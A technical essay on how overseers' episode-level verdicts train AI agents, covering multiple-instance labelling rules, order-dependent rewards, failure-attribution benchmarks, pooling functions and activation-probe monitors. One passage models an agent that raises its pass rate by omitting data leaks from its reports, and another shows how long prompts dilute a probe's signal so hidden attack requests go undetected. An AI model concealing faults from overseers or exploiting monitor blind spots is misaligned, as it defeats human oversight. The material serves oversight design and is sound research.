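An overseer who judges by overall impression follows a metadata rule, even if she couldn't write it down. A metadata rule is right for some requirements. If a traveller sets a budget of €600, a €450 flight and a €200 hotel together exceed it, although either alone would fit. The right summary here is the total cost, not the mean cost per step, which free steps would lower.

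Other summaries are only loosely related to the work. In the trip example, suppose the overseer reads only the step 10 report to the traveller that everything is booked, and passes the trip. The table compares her with an overseer who passes any episode of at most ten steps and one who fails any episode with a fault.

| Episode | Judged by the report | Judged by length | Any fault fails |
|---|---|---|---|
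| Trip as it happened | pass | pass | fail |
| Same trip, but the report admits the leak | fail | pass | fail |
| Faultless trip with extra checks, 12 steps | pass | fail | pass |
| Agent reads the request, books nothing and reports success | pass | pass | fail |

The first two overseers pass an agent that did nothing. One also fails an agent for an honest report, and the other fails an agent for careful checking, though they should want both.

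Under a metadata rule, there may be no good answer to which step caused a verdict. If the overseer judges by the report, the answer is always step 10, which doesn't show where the work went well or badly. If she judges by length, an episode of eleven steps would have passed with any one of them removed, so no step is more responsible than another. A learner that assumes the any-positive rule will still look for a bad step in her failed episodes. Extra checks are more common in long episodes than in short ones, so it may well conclude that checking is misconduct. And if an overseer fails a trip because it reminds her of one that ended badly, the cause lies partly in another episode. The same ten steps might pass with a different overseer, or with the same one a month earlier.

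An agent trained on such verdicts gains by improving whatever enters the summary. Suppose an agent leaks personal data in 20% of its trips, and the overseer passes every trip whose report mentions no problem. If the agent always admits its leaks, it passes 80% of the time. Halving the number of leaks would raise this to 90%, but omitting them from the report would raise it to 100% without reducing the leaks.

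The overseer can check the full record behind a random share q of the reports. This doesn't help if an admitted leak and a concealed one both simply fail, because concealment then costs nothing even when she finds it. Count a pass as 1, an admitted leak as 0 and a discovered concealment as −c. After a leak, concealing it earns on average

(1 − q) − qc,

which is positive unless c is at least (1 − q)/q. If she checks one report in ten, the penalty for concealment has to be at least nine times the value of a pass, and if she checks one in four, three times. She can also make honesty cheaper by giving partial credit for a leak that the agent admits. With half credit and one check in four, the penalty only has to equal the value of a pass.

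## Rules that depend on order or on relations between steps

An agent that asks for approval and then pays has done what most companies want, and an agent that pays and then asks has not. Both episodes contain the same two steps, and a bag has no order. If the label Y is a function of the bag, then

Y({approve, pay}) = Y({pay, approve}),

because the two sides are the same bag. This holds for every rule so far. Counts, averages, signed weights and summaries all give a single label to the 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders of ten different steps. More training data doesn't help, because the learner loses the order before it sees any labels. A designer can either write the order into the description of each step or use a rule that takes relations between steps as input.

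### Adding position or history to each step

The simplest way to represent order is to add the step's number to each instance. The bags {(approve, 1), (pay, 2)} and {(pay, 1), (approve, 2)} are then different, so some rules can treat them differently. The any-positive rule still can't use a payment at step 5 as a witness. The payment is fine if the approval came at step 3 and wrong if it came at step 7, but the instance is (pay, 5) either way. A rule with signed weights can separate these cases by adding a payment's position to the score and subtracting an approval's. With one of each, the total is positive exactly when the payment comes later. This no longer holds with a second payment. With payments at steps 2 and 9 and an approval at step 3, the total is 2 + 9 − 3 = 8, although the agent made the first payment before the approval.

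Adding history to each step's features works better. If each payment has a feature showing whether an approval has already happened, an unapproved payment is a faulty step by itself, and the any-positive rule is enough again. But the designer has to know which part of the history matters.

A designer who doesn't know which earlier steps matter can include all of them in each instance. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, each instance is the whole solution up to a given step, and it is positive if it contains an error. This has two drawbacks. First, the last instance contains the entire solution, so a model can predict the solution's label from it and ignore the rest. In a preliminary experiment that used the highest instance score as the prediction for the whole solution, the model's predictions became meaningless for every instance except the last. Second, once an instance contains an error,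 every longer one does too, so later instances remain positive even if the solution corrects the error. For clarity, the paper's main text considers only reasoning without self-correction, though it adds that a simple transformation extends the method to solutions that backtrack.

### Bags as graphs

*Multi-Instance Learning by Treating Instances As Non-I.I.D. Samples* (Zhou, Sun and Li, 2008) proposes using relations between instances. Its example is three pictures made of the same coloured patches. The blue patches lie close together in two of the pictures and are scattered among orange ones in the third. The three pictures are alike as bags of patches, but the first two should count as more similar to each other than to the third.

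Their first method, MIGraph, turns each bag into a graph. Every instance is a node, and an edge joins two instances whose feature vectors are closer than a set threshold. To compare two bags, MIGraph starts from the bag kernel of Gartner and colleagues and adds the similarities between all pairs of edges, one from each bag. It describes an edge by two numbers for each node the edge joins, the node's number of edges and the edge's share of the node's total edge weight.

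Large bags have too many edges for this, so the second method, miGraph, uses the graph only to set weights. For each instance, it counts how many instances in the bag, including itself, are closer than the bag's average distance, and sets the weight to one divided by that count. It then takes a weighted average of the similarities between instances. If an agent runs the same search nine times and pays once, each search has a weight of 1/9 and the payment a weight of 1, so the episode is treated exactly like one with a single search and a payment. The retries no longer outweigh the payment, but the method cannot express a rule such as "at most three retries".

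On the musk data and three sets of animal photographs, miGraph was 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the plain bag kernel. The gains were much larger on 20 sets of newsgroup posts, where 3% of the posts in a positive bag came from the target topic. The plain kernel's accuracy there ranged from 44.5% to 60.2%, close to guessing, and miGraph's from 55.2% to 87.1%. Zhou and colleagues argue that their methods exploit relations between instances from the same object. But the newsgroup gain probably comes from the weighting alone, because they filled those bags with randomly drawn posts, which have no common source.

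Neither method captures order. The edges have no direction and depend only on the feature vectors, so "approve, then pay" and "pay, then approve" produce the same graph. To capture order, the designer would have to add positions to the features or draw a directed edge from each step to the next.

### Rewards that depend on what came before

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward at each step, and the sum of the rewards is the episode's return. The usual assumption is that rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. A non-Markovian reward also depends on what came before. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with the first study of non-Markovian rewards. It gives the example of a mining task in which the agent earns nothing for bringing ore to the market unless it has first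 picked up its equipment.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, express this with a hidden state h, a memory that changes with every step:

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

Here G is the return, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, R gives the reward, and δ updates the memory h. For the approval rule, h starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent gets approval. A payment earns +1 if h is 1 and −1 if h is 0, so "approve, then pay" has a return of +1 and "pay, then approve" has a return of −1. The payment is the same action in both cases, and only h differs.

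If h can take only a few values, the result is a reward machine, which is a set of nodes with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. Without this limit, the assumption excludes nothing, because h could store the whole episode.

### Learning the rewards from episode totals

Early and colleagues noticed that learning rewards from labelled episodes is a multiple-instance problem, in which the episode is the bag, its return is the bag label and the rewards are hidden instance labels. They tested this on five tasks. In the first four, an agent moves around a square for 100 time steps and earns rewards in a treasure zone. The learner knows the agent's position and action at each step, but not the information that determines the reward.

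| Task | Reward | What the learner has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | treasure costs 1 per step up to step 50, then pays 1 | elapsed time |
| Moving | treasure pays 1, but its zone slides left and right | elapsed time |
| Key | treasure pays 1 only after a visit to the key zone | whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | treasure pays more the longer the agent has charged, up to a limit | charge so far |
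| Lunar Lander | pays for 50 steps on the landing pad, then for taking off and hovering | time on the pad |

Each of the first four data sets had 5,000 episodes of random actions, filtered to include varied outcomes. The 9,762 Lunar Lander episodes came from agents trained on the true rewards. A program computed every label.

The researchers compared four networks. The baseline uses the standard Markovian approach, scoring each step separately and adding up the scores. The other three use an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items.

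- The embedding-space LSTM, an existing design, predicts the return from the memory at the end of the episode. A step's reward is the change in predicted return when the step is added.
- The instance-space LSTM predicts a reward from the memory at every step and adds the rewards up.
- The version with a skip connection also feeds the current step's features directly into the reward prediction, so that the memory only has to hold the past.

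The table gives the mean squared errors on unseen episodes for the Key task and for a simpler test, Dial. In Dial, each instance has a value and turns a dial by some amount, and its reward is its value times the dial's current position.

| Network | Key, return | Key, step reward | Dial, return | Dial, step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without memory | 7.764 | 0.011 | 5.489 | 0.954 |
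| Embedding-space LSTM | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.434 | 0.244 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| With skip connection | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

The baseline can't predict the returns. The embedding-space LSTM predicts them best on Key, but its errors on single steps are about as large as the baseline's. A model can therefore predict an order-dependent label well and still be wrong about which steps produced it. Averaged over the five tasks, the network with the skip connection predicts both returns and step rewards best.

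Early and colleagues then trained new agents on the learned rewards and scored them with the true rewards. At each step the agent received the network's reward and memory, because an agent that doesn't know whether it holds the key can't act sensibly on a reward that depends on it. Agents trained with the skip-connection network came closest to agents that had the true rewards and the true hidden state, and did better than those agents on Timer and Lunar Lander. On Lunar Lander, they were the only agents with learned rewards that reliably learned to hover. Agents that had the true rewards but no hidden state did poorly.

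The network with the skip connection also tolerated bad labels. In almost every comparison, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the labels between episodes before it did as badly as the baseline did with perfect labels. They left Lunar Lander out of this test.

Several choices made the problem easier than it would be with a human overseer. The researchers limited the memory to two numbers because they knew that two were enough. For Lunar Lander, they reported the reward predictions of only the best five of ten training runs, picked by their errors on step rewards, which a designer without the true rewards couldn't measure. An exact return also gives much more information than a pass or a fail. Early and colleagues name human labels as the next step. Those labels might depend on the person's own hidden state, such as a mood or a memory that favours peaks and endings.

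The later paper *The Weakest Link Tells It All* puts the history inside the instance instead of using a hidden state. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) infers a reward machine from an expert's actions instead of from labels, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also aims to recover a reward machine. A reward machine is easier to inspect than an LSTM, but it needs a small set of labelled events, such as "has the key".

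### Final states and uncorrected errors

Many overseers judge an episode by its final state, as tests of a finished program do. Such a verdict depends on order because later steps can overwrite earlier ones. For example, a booking ends up correct if an agent sets the wrong date and then the right one, but not if it sets them in the reverse order.

The verdict also depends on what the overseer counts as part of the final state. At the end of the trip, the traveller has a flight on the right date, a hotel room and a transfer. The trip passes if the overseer checks only these bookings, but fails if she also checks who now holds the traveller's passport scan. Neither check would reveal that the agent had paid without asking, and wrong steps often occur alongside right answers.

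An overseer who reads the whole record can instead fail the episode for any error that the agent left uncorrected:

fail ⇔ some step i is faulty, and no later step j > i corrects it.

In the trip example, step 5 corrects the wrong date in step 4, so that error doesn't count. Nothing corrects the leaked passport scan in step 8, so the episode fails.

The rule fits the hidden-state form if h is the number of uncorrected errors. If each fault gets a reward of −1 and each correction gets +1, the return is minus the number of errors left uncorrected at the end. For the trip, the return is −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. Changing the date gets +1 only because the date was wrong, so the same action would get 0 in an episode without that mistake.

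The table compares these two rules with the any-positive rule, with failure as the positive label.

| Episode | Bookings at the end | Uncorrected errors | Any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip as it happened | pass | fail | fail |
| Scan sent correctly | pass | pass | fail |
| Scan sent correctly, date set right and then wrong | fail | fail | fail |

The last two episodes contain the same steps, so no rule on plain bags can separate them. The choice of rule also affects whether the agent has a reason to correct its errors. If any fault fails the episode, the episode fails at step 4 and the agent gains nothing by fixing the date. Under a rule that counts only uncorrected errors, fixing the date determines whether the episode passes. However, some errors can't be undone. The agent could ask the stranger to delete the scan, and the overseer would have to decide whether that counts as a correction.

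Agents often leave errors uncorrected even when they have the evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) read the records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those (about 60 runs), no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed.

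### Finding the decisive error

An overseer may also want to know which step caused the episode to fail. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, define the decisive error as the earliest step that introduced the error responsible for the failure. One test is whether the episode would have succeeded without the error. In the trip example, an overseer who forgives corrected mistakes would find that removing the error at step 4 changes nothing, while removing the one at step 8 turns the fail into a pass, so step 8 is decisive. If the agent had also booked the hotel in the wrong city, the trip would still fail after removing either error alone, so the test would identify no decisive step.

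Researchers have built several data sets of failed runs with the decisive step marked. Most papers use Who&When, which has 184 runs with labels checked by people. *CatchBench* (2026) also lists AgentErrorBench, with 200 runs annotated by experts, and CUAErrorBench, with 204 failed runs of agents that operate a computer. The largest is *Who&When Pro*, with 12,326 runs. Its developers replayed the start of a successful run and injected an error at one step, and according to *ReCast* (2026) they kept the run only if its outcome then changed from success to failure. The labels therefore meet the counterfactual test by construction. Labels made by people are less certain. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) finds that the marked step in Who&When is typically the earliest detectable problem, which needn't be the one that mattered most. An annotator who labeled the trip this way would mark step 4.

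Finding the step with the original error is hard because the later steps it causes can look worse. A plausible but wrong tool argument may lead to a string of error messages and failed retries, and a method that scores steps separately will then identify the last retry as the error. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues correct for this with a two-stage method called SOAP.

1. Run the steps of many failed episodes through an open language model and record its internal representation of each. Most steps are ordinary, so score a new step by how poorly it fits the patterns that they share.
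2. Use the model's attention weights to estimate how much each later step depends on each earlier one. Add to a step's score a fraction of the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much they depend on it.

Suppose a wrong argument scores 1.2, a harmless next step 0.5 and a failed retry 1.5, so that the retry looks worst. If the harmless step depends only on the wrong argument, the retry depends on the wrong argument with weight 0.6, and the fraction is one half, the wrong argument gains 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.6 × 1.5)/1.6 ≈ 0.44, which raises its score to 1.64. The retry has no later steps and stays at 1.5, so the method attributes the failure to the wrong argument.

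The table gives the share of runs in which each method named exactly the right step. One baseline asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to read the whole record and name the step. ErrorProbe also uses GPT-4o and adds a second stage that checks the first diagnosis. SOAP uses a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Data set | Failed runs | GPT-4o, one reading | ErrorProbe | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
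| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 126 | 14.8% | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58 | 6.9% | 21.8% | 34.5% |
| CORRECT-Error | 2,226 | 28.4% | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 85 | 16.3% | 27.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 91 | 5.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% |

A run can have dozens or hundreds of steps, so these scores are far above chance, but on four of the five sets every method was wrong more than half the time. The tests used half of each set, which is only 29 of the hand-crafted runs, and SOAP's lead over ErrorProbe there is about four runs. SOAP also still needs some step labels to choose its settings.

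Other methods that trace dependencies between steps do about as well. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) reports 46.0% on the algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% on the hand-crafted ones, and *DeFA* (2026) reports gains of 7.6 to 9.8 points over the best of seven earlier methods on Who&When. Withholding the relations between steps lowered *DeFA*'s accuracy.

A classifier can score high on some of these data sets without using relations between steps. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that reads one step at a time. On two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, it found the injected error in 95.2% and 100% of runs. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found it in 58.8% of runs on the second system. In one run, the injected error was an agent's claim that a book was ready to be placed, although according to an earlier step the book wasn't there.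 Recognising that error should take both steps, but the wording of the injected step was enough to identify it.

AFTraj contains both injected errors and natural ones, which agents made on their own. A similar classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The kind of task may explain part of the gap, because most of the injected errors were in coding and mathematics and most of the natural ones were in agentic tasks.

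## Pooling functions: the rule inside a neural network

A neural network that classifies bags usually scores each instance first, for example with the probability pᵢ that instance i is positive, and then combines these scores into one bag score using a pooling function. Training compares only the bag score with the bag label, so the choice of pooling function implicitly sets the MI assumption.

### From instance scores to a bag score

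The table lists six common pooling functions for a bag of n instances. Here m is the mean of the scores, and r, a and b are positive numbers that the designer sets. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

| Pooling function | Bag score | Rule it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max pᵢ | any-positive |
| Mean | m = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | collective |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ pᵢ exp(r pᵢ) / Σ exp(r pᵢ) | weighted collective, with more weight on high scores |
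| Log-sum-exp | (1/r) log((1/n) Σ exp(r pᵢ)) | from collective (small r) to any-positive (large r) |
| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | any-positive, with independent instances |
| Noisy-and | (σ(a(m − b)) − σ(−ab)) / (σ(a(1 − b)) − σ(−ab)) | at least a share b of positive instances |

If the instances are independent, noisy-or, which Diverse Density uses, is the probability that at least one of them is positive. Noisy-and, despite its name, doesn't require every instance to be positive. Its score stays low until the mean instance probability approaches b, then rises. A larger a makes the rise steeper.

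The softmax-weighted mean and log-sum-exp both approach the plain mean as r shrinks and the maximum as r grows. With r = 10, the softmax-weighted mean gives an instance with p = 1 about 22,026 times the weight of one with p = 0. As under the weighted collective rule, a single witness keeps the score of a bag of n instances at 0.5 or more if its relative weight is at least n − 1, so here one witness is enough in bags of up to 22,027 instances.

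### A hundred steps, one of them suspicious

Suppose a network scores each step of an episode, where a high score means the step looks faulty. The table compares three episodes of 100 steps. In the first, one step scores 0.95 and the other 99 score 0.01. In the second, every step scores 0.01. In the third, 60 steps score 0.95 and the other 40 score 0.01. Both r and a are 10, and b is 0.5.

| Pooling function | One step at 0.95 | All steps at 0.01 | 60 steps at 0.95 |
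|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Noisy-or | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Noisy-and | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.68 |

The one suspicious step barely changes the mean and noisy-and scores. The log-sum-exp score falls between the mean and the maximum, because dividing by n inside the logarithm lowers it by up to log(n)/r, here 0.46. Some versions that omit the division give 0.95 for the first episode, but they also give 0.47 for the second, and that score grows with the length of the episode.

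Noisy-or has the same problem in a stronger form. If every step scores 0.01, it gives 0.10 to an episode of 10 steps, passes 0.5 at 69 steps, and reaches 0.63 at 100. That would be correct if each step had an independent 1% chance of being faulty. But a network seldom outputs exactly 0, and 0.01 is often the lowest score it gives to any step. Training on short episodes doesn't push these scores low enough for long ones. To keep a clean episode of 100 steps below 0.5, the network has to score its steps below about 0.007 on average.

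### Which steps the training signal reaches

A network learns by changing its weights to reduce the error on the bag label. The strength of the label's effect on one instance's score depends on the gradient, which is how much the bag score changes per unit change in that instance's score. The table gives the gradients for the episode with one suspicious step.

| Pooling function | Gradient, suspicious step | Gradient, each other step |
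|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 1.07 | −0.0007 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Noisy-or | 0.37 | 0.019 |
| Noisy-and | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

The maximum sends the whole training signal to one instance, and the mean spreads it equally. Suppose an untrained network scores the payment in step 6 of the booked trip at 0.52 and the leaked passport scan in step 8 at 0.50. The trip fails, so under the maximum, training raises only the payment's score. Training corrects this mistake only if payments also occur in episodes that pass. There the payment is again the highest-scoring step, and training lowers its score until the leak overtakes it. Under the mean, the failed trip raises the scores of all ten steps a little. The scores of payments, searches and reports go up in failed episodes and down in passed ones, while those of leaks mostly go up.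 This is safer at the start of training but slow, and in long episodes the signal for each step becomes very weak.

The softmax-weighted mean can have negative gradients. Slightly raising a step's low score gives that step more weight, which can pull the average down by more than the higher score adds to it. The softmax-weighted mean is therefore not monotone, even though it closely approximates a rule that is.

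Noisy-or trains differently on negative and positive bags. For a negative bag, the usual training error is −log(1 − P), where P is the bag score. With noisy-or, this equals the sum of −log(1 − pᵢ) over the instances, so each instance is a separate negative example, as the any-positive rule implies. For a positive bag, the instances share the training signal in proportion to their scores, when the signal is measured on the raw numbers before the network converts them into probabilities. The suspicious step gets 49% of it and the other 99 steps get 51% between them.

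Fujikawa and Sato (2026) prove a more general result in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*. If only s of the T instances in a positive bag carry any signal, the squared length of the gradient is larger under the maximum than under the mean by a factor that grows at least in proportion to (T/s)². With one informative instance in 100, (T/s)² is 10,000, the square of the 1-to-0.01 ratio in the table. They add that the comparison holds for a network with given weights and doesn't prove that a whole network trains faster with the maximum.

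### Pooling scores or pooling feature vectors

A network can also pool before it scores. Baručić and Kybic (2025), in *Multiple Instance Learning: Attention to Instance Classification*, write both designs in one form,

g(A{f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)}),

where A is the pooling function. In the first design, f gives each instance a score and g does nothing. In the second, f turns each instance into a feature vector, A pools the vectors into one, and a final classifier g scores the result. Two networks with confusingly similar names are the standard examples. The basic version of mi-Net takes the maximum of the instance scores, whereas MI-Net pools feature vectors and ends in an ordinary layer whose weights can be positive or negative.

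The difference affects whether a missing instance can count as evidence. The basic mi-Net is monotone, because an extra instance can't lower a maximum. MI-Net has no such limit. Suppose failure is the positive label, and f produces two features that equal 1 for a step that leaks personal data and for a step that asks for approval. The maximum of each feature over the episode, v₁ and v₂, records whether such a step occurred. The final layer can then learn the score

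2v₁ − 2v₂ + 1,

with a cut-off of 0. An episode with neither kind of step scores 1 and fails, because nobody asked for approval. Adding a request for approval lowers the score to −1, and the episode passes. If it also contains a leak, it scores 1 and fails again.

Here the absence of a step is a good reason to fail the episode, but mi-Net could never learn this rule. In other domains, a network that can learn from absence is dangerous. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) points out that a doctor should diagnose cancer only because there is cancer in the sample, but such a network could learn to diagnose it because something unrelated is missing. The paper includes tests that expose these networks. To pool features and keep the rule monotone, a designer can take the maximum of each feature and forbid negative weights in the layers that follow. Some malware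 detectors have a similar restriction, so a feature can only count towards calling a file malicious.

Attention pooling, the baseline in the earlier experiment with handwritten 7s and 9s, computes

z = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ, with αᵢ = exp(w · tanh(Vhᵢ)) / Σ exp(w · tanh(Vhⱼ)),

where hᵢ is the feature vector of instance i, and the network learns w and V. The weights αᵢ add up to 1. If g is a single linear layer, which is common, the bag score is

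v · z + c = α₁(v · h₁ + c) + … + αₙ(v · hₙ + c),

a weighted mean of instance scores. Attention pooling then encodes the weighted collective rule, with raw scores in place of probabilities. Absence can count here too. If ordinary steps score 1, and a request for approval scores −1 with 100 times the weight, ten ordinary steps average 1, while nine ordinary steps and a request average −0.83.

With a linear final layer, attention pooling can't express the rule for the door with two different locks, because the key chain {A, B} gets a score between those of {A, A} and {B, B}. The network needs either more layers after the pooling or several attention heads, each with its own weights, so that each head can give the most weight to a different key.

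Rymarczyk and colleagues compared these designs on two small sets of cancer images, 58 breast biopsies and 100 images of colon tissue. In both sets, an image is positive if it contains at least one cell of a certain kind, so the any-positive rule holds exactly. The table gives the AUC on images not used in training.

| What the network pools | Breast | Colon |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, by maximum | 0.612 | 0.914 |
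| Scores, by mean | 0.719 | 0.866 |
| Feature vectors, by maximum | 0.650 | 0.918 |
| Feature vectors, by mean | 0.796 | 0.940 |
| Feature vectors, by attention | 0.856 | 0.973 |

Taking the maximum score, which matches the any-positive rule exactly, did worst on the breast images. A likely reason is that the network then learns from only one patch per image, and there were only 58 images. On the colon images, taking the maximum did better than averaging scores but worse than attention.

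Here too, a network can classify bags well and instances poorly. Baručić and Kybic trained networks on 400 images of lymph nodes, each cut into about 9,000 patches. In the images with a tumour, about a tenth of the patches showed it. Attention pooling reached an AUC of 0.877 on whole images and 0.888 on single patches, while an mi-Net that pools scores by log-sum-exp reached 0.798 on images and 0.906 on patches. When they removed healthy patches from the positive images, so that the tumour made up a larger share of each, attention pooling got better at classifying images and worse at classifying patches. This is probably because a few tumour patches were enough to get the image right, so raising the scores of the rest would have reduced the training loss very little.

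Attention weights are a poor substitute for instance scores because they add up to 1 in every bag. Some step gets the largest weight even in an episode with no bad steps, and if an episode has 50 equally bad steps, each gets a weight of at most 0.02.

### Learning with a known pooling function

Longer bags need only slightly more training data, provided that the learner knows the pooling function. Sabato and Tishby prove this in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* using the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A larger VC dimension means that learning takes more data. If the instance classifiers have VC dimension d and no bag has more than N instances, the VC dimension of the bag classifiers is at most the larger of 16 and 2d log₂(2eN). For d = 10, the bound is 115 for bags of ten, 182 for bags of a hundred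 and 248 for bags of a thousand. This holds for any rule that turns yes/no instance labels into a bag label, and they prove related results for numerical scores under the maximum and the mean. The guarantee covers only bag labels. If every bag contains one positive and one negative instance, the any-positive rule makes every bag positive, and the learner can't tell which instance is which, however much data it has.

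### Probes that read a model's activations

The pooling function matters a great deal for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). A developer usually has one label for a whole text, such as "harmful" or "harmless", so the text is the bag and its tokens are the instances. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. If a probe scores each token before pooling, a developer can show the scores as a heat map over the text, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does with a probe that averages them.

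In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and compared six ways of pooling. Attention, the softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean did best, with small differences between them. The plain mean was strongest when training data was scarce. Reading only the last token did consistently badly, and the maximum came close to the best probes on only one data set, a collection of doctor-patient conversations. The researchers' explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, while a few specific words may be enough in the medical conversations.

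The ranking changes when the evidence is a small part of a very long text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained nearly all of the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested them on prompts that were mostly computer code with a short request somewhere inside. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers also used short prompts to choose each probe's cut-off, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

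| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Sum of maxima, one per head | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Sum of maxima, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Maximum over windows of ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean misses almost every attack because a 900-token request makes up only a thousandth of the average over 900,000 tokens. Attention dilutes the signal too, but less severely. Suppose a request contains 100 tokens that signal an attack, each with 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. These tokens hold 95% of the total weight in a 5,000-token prompt but only 10% in a 900,000-token prompt.

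Maximum pooling fails in the opposite way, because false alarms add up with length, as the automatic checker's did over a long episode. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the cut-off, and tokens are independent, the probe flags about 5% of harmless prompts with 5,000 tokens and nearly all of those with 900,000. The probes in the table add up one maximum per head, and each maximum tends to rise with length, which may be why the probe with 20 heads flagged far more harmless prompts. A sum of maxima is close to an r-of-k rule, since a prompt scores high when enough heads each have a high-scoring token.

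The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the maximum over the windows. This puts a collective rule inside an any-positive rule, so a text is positive if some short passage is positive on average. One stray high score is less likely to trigger it, and harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful passage. The window length is also an assumption. With plain averages, the episode of 100 steps with one step at 0.95 scores 0.10 under a window of ten and 0.48 under a window of two, so a designer who wants to catch single-step faults needs a short window or a low cut-off.

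These error rates depend on cut-offs that the researchers set on short prompts. They don't show whether the mean still ranked long attacks above long harmless prompts. If it did, a separate cut-off for long prompts would recover some of the attacks. Fujikawa and Sato used AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, to compare probes that detect factual errors in a model's answers. Their probe computes 256 features for each token, then pools each feature separately, by maximum or by mean. The table shows the results on long answers.

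| Model that wrote the answers | Limit, tokens | Average length | AUC, mean | AUC, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 256 | 188 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1,024 | 391 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 256 | 237 | 0.669 | 0.750 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 1,024 | 922 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 256 | 241 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 1,024 | 983 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

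The maximum was better in all six comparisons. Its lead grew with length on the two models whose answers became about four times as long, from 8.1 to 12.1 points on Mistral Nemo and from 2.8 to 4.6 points on the larger Llama. The lead shrank slightly on the smaller Llama, whose answers only doubled in length. These results fit the idea that averaging hurts more as texts grow, but the evidence is weak because the prompts and the share of wrong answers also changed with the token limit. At 1,024 tokens, the training sets for the two larger models contained only 69 and 35 answers with errors. The labels came from another language model, GPT-5 mini.

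The maximum kept its advantage only when the network computed its features before pooling. When Fujikawa and Sato pooled the raw activations first, the maximum lost 0.7 to 5.7 points on short answers and did worse than the mean in nine of twelve comparisons. The mean changed by at most 0.2 points. Taking the maximum of each raw activation separately builds a vector from different tokens' values, which may destroy combinations that were meaningful within one token.

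Changing the pooling function after training can also reduce accuracy. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a test in which a probe trained on the last token of each text scored every token, and the highest score was used. This did worse than scoring only the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 in AUC. The test doesn't show that the maximum is a bad choice for a probe trained on all tokens. Kramár and colleagues found something similar when they trained an attention probe and then replaced its weighted average with maxima. It flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, against 7.76% for a probe that used maxima from the start. But a probe they trained on windows and then scored with maxima flagged only 1.85%, so changing the pooling isn't always harmful.

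## What goes wrong when a model assumes the wrong rule

A learner that assumes the wrong rule can infer wrong step labels from correct verdicts. In the three-strikes calculation, each episode has ten steps, and each step has an independent 10% chance of being faulty. Out of 1,000 such episodes, about 930 pass because they have fewer than three faulty steps, but they contain about 775 of the roughly 1,000 faulty steps. A learner that assumes the any-positive rule labels every step in the passing episodes as sound, so it trains on 77% of the faulty steps with the wrong label.

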